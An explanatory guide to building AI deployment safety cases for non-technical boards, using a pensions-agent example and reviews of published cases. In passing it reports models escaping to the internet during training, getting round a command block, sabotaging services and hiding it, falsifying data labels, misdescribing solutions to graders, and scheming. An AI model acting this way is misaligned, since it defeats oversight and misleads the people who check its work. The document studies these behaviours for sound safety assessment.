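# How to structure an AI deployment safety case for non-technical decision makers

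## What a safety case is and who decides on it

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation, rail and defence have written safety cases for decades, usually for someone who had to decide whether a plant could start up or an aircraft could fly. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

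The decision maker is the person or body that approves, limits, delays or refuses a deployment and answers for the result. Many decision makers are not engineers, so a chief executive, hospital board or government official may have to approve an AI system without being able to read its test code. A safety case for these readers has to explain what follows from the technical work and where that work could be wrong.

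### Claim, evidence and argument

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for what is now the UK AI Security Institute, lists three ingredients of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Suppose the owner of an office building wants to open its lift to the public. The claim is that the lift can safely carry up to eight passengers until the next inspection in twelve months. The evidence is a load test with weights heavier than eight people, a test of the emergency brake, and an inspector's report on the cables. The argument is that a cabin can fall because the load is too great or because a cable snaps, and that the load test addresses the first danger while the cable inspection and brake test address the second.

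Once the owner has set the case out like this, other people can and should challenge it. The evidence doesn't cover the doors, which can also injure people, and the owner may have replaced the cables after the inspector's visit. Each of these is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. The claim also covers only passengers, so a removal firm that wheels a piano into the cabin is outside the operating envelope, the conditions under which the case holds. For an AI system, the operating envelope is the users, tasks, tools, permissions and model version that the case covers.

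*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case with the same parts for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account could use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence consists of test results, a report from outside attackers and a forecast of how far later improvements would raise the model's abilities. The scope includes an expiry condition, which requires the developer to write a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin. The sketch is an illustration, and the paper does not suggest that a real case of this shape would be good enough. It does show why a precise claim helps, since a board can debate a limit of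 one in ten million a year much more easily than a claim that the system is "safe".

### From nuclear licensing to a general method

Histories of safety cases usually begin with Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which put operators under a licensing regime that requires them to justify the safety of their plant. Aviation, rail and defence adopted the idea later. Buhl and colleagues link its spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly assured safety by following design rules. Critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Medical devices followed later still, when the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2010 calling for safety cases from makers of infusion pumps.

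With a compliance checklist, the regulator lists the required measures and the company shows that it took them. In a goal-based regime, the regulator sets the outcome, and the company chooses how to reach it and argues in a safety case that it has done so. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. "We tested the model with state-of-the-art techniques" would satisfy a checklist, but in a safety case it is one piece of evidence, and the developer must also explain why those were the right tests and why the results were good enough.

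The goal-based approach fits AI fairly well, because nobody yet knows what the right checklist would contain and any list would probably go out of date within months. But critics cited by Buhl and colleagues say that safety cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way, which is weak support for treating an approved case as a certificate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the word "defensible" in its definition of a safety case. The word fits, because a case is worth about as much as its authors' ability to defend it against someone looking for flaws.

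### How it differs from the documents developers already publish

A test report records what testers did and what happened. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's published account of what a model is for, how the developer trained and tested it, and what its known limits are. A risk assessment estimates what harm could occur, how likely it is and how bad it would be. All three can supply material for a safety case, but none requires the developer to commit to the conclusion that a specific use is safe enough, give the reasons, and state the conditions that must hold.

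Google's October 2026 documents for its Gemini 4 Argon model show that a company can publish a lot without giving readers enough to interpret it. The model card has 14 pages, and the accompanying safety and security report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has 217. In a commentary also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, found the report frustrating because he often met scores that he had no way to interpret. He was also uneasy about the model card's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". A reader who does not know the thresholds, or why Google chose them, learns little more than that Google's staff passed the model.

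Safety cases can also be confused with safety frameworks. A framework is a company-wide policy on how to assess and limit risks, while a safety case concerns one system. A developer might argue in a safety case that its new model stays below every danger threshold in the framework. Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release.

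### Five kinds of evidence

Most of the technical evidence in an AI safety case falls under five headings.

| Kind of evidence | What it is | The question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Planned tests of what a model can do or tends to do. | Can the model do the harmful thing, and does it tend to, under test? |
| Behaviour under changed conditions | Observations of the system when users, tasks, tools or surroundings differ from those in training and testing. Such a difference is a distribution shift. | Will the test results still hold where we mean to use it? |
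| Red-team findings | Failures found by a red team: people or automated systems assigned to search for ways to make the system fail. | What can a determined opponent make it do, and with how much effort? |
| Interpretability | Findings about a model's internal workings, as opposed to its outputs. | Is something going on inside the model that its behaviour does not reveal? |
| Monitoring | Records from monitors, systems that watch a deployed model's outputs, actions, written reasoning or internal activity and flag problems. | If it goes wrong after release, will we notice in time to act? |

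One tool can serve under two headings. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, as the first layer of its monitoring. Other models then check the reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model reached the live internet during a training run in September 2026, this system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. For a decision maker, this is decent evidence that the monitor can catch that sort of escape. It doesn't show how many quieter problems the monitor missed, because nobody has a record of those.

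### The people who decide, and what they can see

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision maker acts on it. The reviewer sees less of the underlying material than the developer, and the decision maker sees less still.

A developer's chief executive in principle has full access to the model, the training records, the raw test logs and the people who produced them. But chief executives have limited time and technical knowledge, so they mostly rely on summaries by their own staff, some of whom will have spent months working to release the model. Safety committees, which exist partly to correct for this, can question engineers and ask for more tests, but their power over the outcome varies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders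 recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Boards normally see only what management brings them, unless a rule entitles them to more. OpenAI included such a rule in its September 2026 guidelines for training runs. The board's safety committee may see the safety documentation itself, and auditors must have enough access to check it, according to 卜 (Bu) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the Centre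 for the Governance of AI, objects that Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Regulators usually start from the company's own account. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks, including the EU's, require developers to include their reasons for deployment in a report on the model. For anything the law doesn't require, a regulator depends on what the company volunteers. Google's wording, for instance, lets it choose whether to inform governments about a risk and what to tell them. It says it "aims" to inform them when a model with dangerous capabilities poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that the information "may" include test results and plans for reducing the risk.

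Outside assessors can sometimes examine more of an AI system than the people they inform can. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models among the things they may examine. They report their findings but have no vote on the release.

Executives at a firm that buys a model have the least to go on. They can inspect their own side thoroughly: which staff will use the system, which databases it can reach, what a mistake would cost. They can also run their own trials. With a closed model they cannot examine the training data or the internal activity, and they rarely see the developer's full test records. (Some developers let anyone download the model itself, which helps only a buyer with the skills to study it.)

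Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this position in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They concluded that such a buyer needs a component safety case, which is the developer's case for the model on its own. The buyer can then build it into a larger case for the product. Developers do not currently supply component safety cases to customers. The researchers chose to study the risk of a model secretly working against its users partly because Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already published an analysis of that risk that could be used in place of a component safety case.

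### How far AI developers had got by late 2026

In 2024 the safety case for AI was mainly a proposal. Buhl and colleagues urged developers to start writing safety cases and to commit to using them in deployment decisions. Clymer and colleagues were among those who wanted developers to argue that the probability of an AI system causing a catastrophe would stay below an acceptable level for as long as it was deployed. The UK institute supported the idea but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Two years later the practice was still patchy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used safety cases for partial or specific risks.

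Google has the most explicit written rule. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 of the company's framework appeared in April 2026 and was still the newest in late September. The rule applies when a model reaches a critical capability level, the point at which it could, without safeguards, add to the risk of severe harm, for example by giving real help to people attempting a biological or chemical attack. Google's staff must then add a safety case to their assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and the governance function must accept both before general release. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk use inside the company. If later monitoring leads to a material change in the safety case, the case goes back for review.

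Under this rule, a model that reaches only the lower "tracked" levels, where the harm would be significant but not severe, gets a risk assessment but no safety case. When judging whether a risk of misuse is acceptable, Google may also consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may count the added risk of its own model as low. This is a defensible way to reason about added harm, but an official who takes "acceptable" to mean that the overall risk is low could be badly misled.

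In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Its guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and The Indian Express noted that they left out internal and external deployment. Seven weeks later, on November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

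The November statement is good evidence that OpenAI has a process, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the cases, which a decision maker elsewhere would have to read to judge. The company has shown that it can refuse a release. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty about its own actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The reason given was poor test results. The Astra decision does not show whether a written safety case would have stopped a model with better scores and a less visible fault.

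## Stating the decision, the claim and the argument

A board that asks "is it safe?" will usually hear "yes, with some caveats", and that answer doesn't tell anyone what to do next. It is better to start from the decision. Suppose a company that pays out pensions wants to use an AI agent, which is a model that can operate software as well as write text. The agent would read letters from pensioners who have changed banks and draft the new payment details, and a clerk would approve each draft. The board has four options:

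- approve the agent for all 200 clerks from next month;
- approve it with limits, for example for twenty clerks at one office, on pensions below £1,000 a month;
- delay until the supplier has tested the agent on forged letters, with a date for the new decision;
- refuse, and keep doing the work by hand.

These options need different amounts of evidence. The tests may be good enough for a trial with twenty clerks but far too limited for the whole company, and a board that sees only a case for full approval can't tell whether a trial would be justified. Refusing has risks too, since clerks working by hand also send money to the wrong people. Anyone proposing a delay should specify what evidence would end it, because otherwise the delay becomes a refusal that nobody has to justify.

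In their study of the fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues recommend writing down the decision, with enough context for someone to take responsibility for the outcome, and the reasons for framing it that way. The framing matters because it can exclude options. If management had asked the pensions board to choose between two suppliers' agents, the board would have started its meeting without the option of having no agent.

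### What a top-level claim has to contain

The top-level claim is the single statement about safety that the rest of the case has to support. A usable one has five parts.

| Part | What the author has to settle | Pensions example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which bad outcome, and how bad | More than £1 million of pension money goes to the wrong accounts |
| Threshold | How likely is too likely | 1 in 1,000 |
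| Operating envelope | Which users, tasks, tools, permissions and model version | 200 trained clerks, letters in English, one named version, no power to release payments |
| Period | How long the claim holds | Twelve months, or until the supplier changes the model |
| Baseline | What to compare the risk with | The same work done by hand |

The full claim is that the chance of the agent sending more than £1 million to the wrong accounts over the next twelve months is below 1 in 1,000, while trained clerks use this version to draft changes and approve each one themselves. The author reports the corresponding chance for the manual process alongside it. These figures are invented, but a board member with no technical training could challenge any of them.

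Published cases are often vaguer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked from a template whose top-level claim was that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They suggested an alternative form, in which the probability of misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage, or more than a stated number of deaths, is no higher than a stated percentage. This follows from the usual definition of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the international safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and the severity of harm, and the phrase "no unacceptable risk" leaves both blank. A developer who fills them in also gains something, because a modest claim with a number in it is easier to support than a claim of no risk at all. (The percentage in the claim is separate from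 anyone's confidence in the argument for it, just as a forecast of rain is separate from the forecaster's record.)

The decision maker should set the threshold, preferably before the test results arrive, because a team that has already seen its score will be tempted to choose a threshold it just passes. British safety law offers a second kind of limit. Under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues think this helps with the most extreme AI harms. If the severity of a catastrophe is effectively infinite, multiplying it by even a negligible probability gives a useless answer, but a board can still ask what else the developer could reasonably do.

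The operating envelope needs as much care as the numbers. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, decision makers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and most organisations don't list such misuse systematically. For the pensions company, an obvious example is a relative who forges a letter.

### Absolute and marginal risk

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute claims from marginal ones. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. A marginal claim is that the system is at least as safe as something else, such as its previous version or the people who do the job now. Safety case writers often choose the marginal form because they cannot measure absolute safety.

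Suppose clerks working by hand get 40 in every 100,000 changes wrong, and clerks with the agent get 36 wrong. The marginal claim is true, but the absolute claim is false if the board had decided to tolerate no more than 20. Both claims can appear in the same set of slides, and the board will probably base its vote on the one in the title. The total number of mistakes can also rise while the error rate falls. If the agent makes the work so cheap that the company takes on three more pension funds and handles 400,000 changes a year instead of 100,000, the company will make 144 mistakes a year instead of 40.

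An author who swaps an absolute claim for a marginal one is asking whether the risk is bigger than one we already live with, instead of whether it is low enough. That may be a sensible question, but it depends on someone having found the existing risk acceptable. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often relied on a baseline without establishing how safe it was. Google's allowance for what rival companies have already released is a marginal test.

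Baselines can also drift. If a company accepts any new version that is no more than 5% worse than the last, after ten updates the system could be 63% worse than the original, even though every approval followed the rule. Comparing each version with the original prevents this.

The opposite swap also causes trouble. A board that applied its limit of 20 strictly would reject the agent and keep a manual process that makes 40 mistakes. The board needs to see both figures and know which one the top-level claim is about.

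### From the claim down to the evidence

Most AI safety cases use a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, named after the three parts of a safety case. The author starts with the top-level claim and asks what would have to be true for it to hold. Each answer becomes a sub-claim, and the author keeps dividing the sub-claims until they are narrow enough to check directly against evidence.

The template that Barrett, Fox and colleagues used divides its claim about cyber risk into two sub-claims. The first is that the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Together they cover every attack, because an attack is either conventional or novel. The author should write this reason down even though it seems obvious, so that readers can object to it.

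Authors are more likely to skip the reason at the bottom, where the evidence meets the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise the same template for placing evidence directly under the sub-claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. Suppose testers gave a model fifty hacking exercises and it failed all of them. To get from those fifty failures to "no risk of novel attacks", the developer has to argue that a model able to invent an attack would have solved at least some of the exercises, and that the model was really trying. A board that reads those two statements can see where the doubt lies without knowing anything about hacking.

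For the pensions claim, a short tree might look like this:

```
CLAIM: Over twelve months, the chance that the agent sends more
than £1 million to the wrong accounts is below 1 in 1,000.
|
|-- The agent seldom drafts a wrong change on test letters.
|     Evidence: evaluations
|
|-- It does about as well on our own letters and systems.
|     Evidence: behaviour under changed conditions
|
|-- A fraudster cannot easily trick it into a wrong change.
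|     Evidence: red-team findings
|
|-- Its good test results do not come from recognising the test.
|     Evidence: interpretability
|
|-- If wrong changes begin, we will stop them before the losses
    reach £1 million.
      Evidence: monitoring
```

These sub-claims support the top claim because a loss of £1 million would take a long run of wrong changes that nobody stops. The agent could make wrong changes because it makes ordinary mistakes, because a fraudster deceives it, or because it behaves worse in deployment than it did in testing. Monitoring limits how long the run can last.

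Setting the case out like this makes gaps easier to find. For example, no branch of the tree covers the possibility that the company's old payment software could drop a digit from a change the agent drafted correctly. The company may also have no interpretability evidence, since it is buying a closed model. It should then keep that branch and mark it as empty, because a board that never sees the branch will not know to ask about it. Even if all five branches contain evidence, the author has to explain how that evidence together supports the figure of 1 in 1,000.

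Goal Structuring Notation is an older and more elaborate way of drawing the same thing. It uses "goals" for claims, "strategies" for arguments and "solutions" for references to evidence, and it adds symbols for context and assumptions. Feakins and colleagues prefer it, and cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this form. For a non-technical reader the choice hardly matters. Either diagram is useful if it includes the reasons, but a neat layout can make it hard to notice when they are missing.

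### The main types of argument

Most AI safety cases use one or more of three arguments, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues separate by what the model is able to do. In an inability argument, the model could not cause the harm. In a safeguards argument, which specialists call a control argument, the model could cause the harm but something prevents it, such as a filter, a missing permission or a person who approves each action. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause the harm but will not, because of how it tends to behave.

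The pensions agent can write a wrong account number, so its owners cannot use an inability argument. They rely mainly on safeguards, because the agent cannot release money and a clerk checks its drafts. They also rely partly on trust in the agent, because no clerk will catch every error.

Inability is the most comfortable argument for a decision maker because it doesn't depend on the model's motives or on anyone's vigilance. In its strong form, it holds however people use or modify the model. But as models improve, it is also the first argument that developers can no longer make.

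A safeguards argument lasts longer but depends on more conditions. Lee and colleagues' example includes promises that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous abilities, and that nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Some developers go further and argue that their restrictions would contain the model even if it were working against them.

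A trustworthiness argument is the hardest to support, because the evidence is mostly good behaviour in tests, and the developer has to show that the model would behave just as well outside them.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, gives sixteen examples of more specific arguments and rates each on how soon a developer could make it, how much confidence it could provide and how well it would apply to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and are more than two years old, but they are a good reason to be suspicious of any case that rests on a single argument.

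### The case for, the case against and what remains

Assurance 2.0, a method that the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, makes room in the case for defeaters, such as the unchecked doors in the lift example, and treats them formally. The case should leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. People check this by examining the case from three perspectives.

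The positive view presents the argument for the claim and the evidence supporting it. For the negative view, reviewers go through the argument step by step and collect defeaters. They may also build a counter-case, a full argument that the system is not safe to deploy. The last view covers residual doubts that people have examined, could not remove and knowingly accept.

One defeater for the pensions case is that clerks who approve 300 drafts a day will stop reading them. The company can reduce this risk, for instance by capping the number of drafts or inserting deliberate errors to check whether clerks notice. Another defeater is that criminals may invent a kind of forgery that no tester has thought of. The company can't rule that out, so it estimates the likely loss, explains why it can bear it and asks the board to accept that specific residual doubt. If nobody had considered new forgeries,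 the risk would be just as large, but it would be a gap in the case rather than a residual doubt. The distinction is useful in meetings because people often say "every system has some residual risk" about risks that nobody has looked into.

### A published example: Google DeepMind's case on scheming

The robotics study used an analysis that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 in place of a supplier's safety case. The analysis concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Phuong and colleagues claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming.

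The argument has two branches. In the first, Phuong and colleagues argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in. In the second, they used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, which is enough if both are necessary. With this structure, Google didn't have to show that the model had good intentions, which is much harder.

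*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports what six reviewers found after spending about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and its openness about some of its own defeaters, but found most of the parts of a usable top-level claim missing or vague.

Google had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by the whole company, which has about 185,000 people and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Google also had not explained what would make the case expire,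 even though developers want models to have situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth, which make products more useful.

The reviewers also criticised the argument that a model would need exceptional stealth. The argument is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Google's researchers said they had supported this with threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples.

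The reviewers offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. The examples are imperfect because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But they show that one bad change can get past normal oversight and do enormous damage, which counts against an argument that assumes it can't.

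The reviewers weighed the test results by asking whether those results were more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show expert stealth on the tasks Google had designed, but weak support to the claim that mattered, that the model lacked such stealth in real use. They reached much the same verdict on situational awareness. An executive might reasonably approve a small, closely watched internal trial on this evidence, but it would be a poor basis for letting the model change the code behind Search.

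Google's researchers themselves listed important defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, but still expected the case to hold for the near future. They did not estimate how large the remaining risks were or explain why Google should accept them, so the case largely lacked an assessment of residual doubt.

In fairness to Google, the reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used the document to make a deployment decision or whether it was only a research exercise, but they judged it by the standards for a decision. They attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google in particular. If a document doesn't name the decision it supports, a decision maker can't be sure it was meant to support one.

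### Tests at release and safety over a system's life

The reviewers argued in their counter-case that product tests can never be enough for a system able to cause severe harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require assurance about the process and the organisation behind the product. Feakins and colleagues make a similar objection to AI safety cases in general. They say that people writing these cases argue a model is safe because its developer tested it at release and found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing what a bird strike does to a propeller is only one step among many.

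Safety engineers begin by listing hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They eliminate those they can and make the rest less likely or less severe. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues apply this to a model that might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The hazard begins in the training data, which is too large for developers to remove all the dangerous knowledge it contains. So they train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further protection because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk. A board needs this history, not just the final test scores, to ask why the developer stopped where it did.

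Advocates of AI safety cases point to the long use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. The critique also argues that this record does not support AI developers' safety cases if they keep the name but drop the methods, and that the document may then be little more than a paper exercise. This seems right even if one doubts that the old methods would work well on AI.

Lee and colleagues had set out good reasons for such doubts two months before the critique appeared. Aircraft engineers work from precise specifications and know how the parts fail. AI developers train a model on a vast amount of text with a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and then test it to find out what it can do. There is no settled design knowledge that connects training choices to safe behaviour, and nobody can list all the hazards beforehand. On this view, the argument relies so heavily on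 testing because most of the knowledge comes from it. Feakins and colleagues concede part of this, since they expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

The reply justifies relying heavily on tests, but not leaving out the design choices developers made, such as which data they filtered and which tools they gave the model. If hazards keep appearing after release, the case should also be tied closely to what happens in use, yet no more than about 10% of the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed linked claims to operational monitoring and to decisions about the system. The reply is even less useful to a buyer. The pensions company can analyse the hazards in its own process by ordinary means, and its decision not to let the agent release payments is a design choice that works regardless of how well anyone understands the model.

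*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative. Like the critique, it comes from the University of York. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the approach covers the whole system. Phuong and colleagues made a claim about a model's abilities and said little about its surroundings. Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was summarising research notes or editing Android would have come near the top of a whole-system argument.

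This suits buyers, who know their own setting better than any supplier does, but it doesn't give them the information they lack about the model. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) apply the York approach to general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, such as assistants that talk to patients and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. They acknowledge that methods designed for one specific context may be inadequate because the development of these models is so complex. The pensions company could describe its clerks, letters and payment software in full and still be missing the supplier's own safety case.

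## What evaluation results can and cannot show

Suppose the supplier reports that the pensions agent drafted the right payment details for all 300 letters in a test. This is a good result, but the test is far too small to show that the agent is more accurate than the clerks.

### Ability and tendency

Some evaluations test what a model can do and others test what it tends to do, and a pass means something different in each case. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for tendencies such as flattering users or helping people with misuse, and separately for the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight.

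The pensions agent has no permission to release payments. In a test of ability, the testers would tell it to get round that restriction, give it time and tools, and count its successes. In a test of tendency, they would give it ordinary work, block one of its actions and watch what it did next. If the agent passes the first test, it tried to get round the restriction and couldn't, which supports an inability argument. If it passes the second, it didn't try, but it might have succeeded if it had. That result supports only a trustworthiness argument about situations like those tested.

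If a model succeeds even once in a test of ability, it can do the task. One lapse in a test of tendency proves only that the model sometimes behaves that way, so the board needs to know how often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of both tendency and capability. In one tendency test, a second model blocked a command as unsafe. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when OpenAI's researchers told Astra to sabotage copies of the company's own services and hide it, Astra sometimes succeeded without setting off the most urgent alarm. A decision maker can conclude that Astra is less inclined than Sol to get round a block, but not that it would be unable to.

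A system can also behave well for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known program that earned rewards for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. It would have passed every test that left the coin there.

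### How much a clean run can prove

Let p be the true chance that the agent gets a letter wrong. It gets one letter right with probability 1 − p, and n independent letters all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the error rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

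If an agent passes all 300 tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/300, or 1%. An agent that got one letter in a hundred wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it leaves open in a million uses |
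|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 400 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

In the earlier example, clerks working by hand got 40 changes in every 100,000 wrong, or 0.04%. The supplier would need 7,500 letters without a mistake to show that the agent is no worse, and 15,000 to show that it meets the board's limit of 20 in 100,000. Even an agent slightly better than the clerks, at 36 mistakes in 100,000, would probably make a mistake in either run, since it would average two or three in 7,500 letters. Failures raise the upper bound on the failure rate, to about 1.6% after one failure in 300 tests and about 2.1% after two.

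Small tests are least informative about fairly safe models. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were enough to reveal the problem in the older model, but a team that ran only a hundred with Astra would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

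The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. If the supplier wrote ten letters and changed the names to make 300, the board has closer to ten tests. If all 300 letters were neatly typed, the bound does not apply to handwritten ones. Developers often choose unrepresentative tests on purpose. OpenAI builds its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Such tests are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how many users will come to harm. Tests also miss failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new failures in internal use that led the company to pause access.

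### Weak tests, worn-out tests and wrong marks

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, with better prompts, more tools, extra training or more time. If testers do it badly, their results understate the model's ability. For this reason, OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound.

Refusals can lower a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, as one of OpenAI's biology tests shows. The test has 60 questions on practical knowledge that someone trying to make a biological weapon might lack, and OpenAI treats the experts' score of 80% as a warning level. Astra scored 63%, below that level. However, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The higher score probably overstates what Astra knows, but it is the right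 one to use when claiming that the model lacks this knowledge, because a refusal is not evidence that the knowledge is missing.

If the supplier tests the pensions agent's accuracy half-heartedly, the agent looks worse than it is and the company may miss out on a useful tool. A developer who puts as little effort into testing a dangerous ability makes the model look safer than it is, so an executive should be more suspicious of a low score for a dangerous ability than of a low score for a useful one.

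Contamination means that the model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones. The model can then recall answers without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Keeping the questions private helps, and OpenAI and its partner never published the 60 biology questions.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On one version of HealthBench, a test of medical answers, five recent OpenAI models all scored between 95.1 and 95.6. On a version for clinicians, the same five ranged from 51.8 to 64.7. A board that saw only the first set of scores would think the models were interchangeable.

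Graders, whether people or programs, also make mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had set up the test incorrectly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that automatic graders correctly marked some runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 as cheating, but the graders seemed wrong until closer inspection because the model had misdescribed its solutions. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the runs, including ones that passed.

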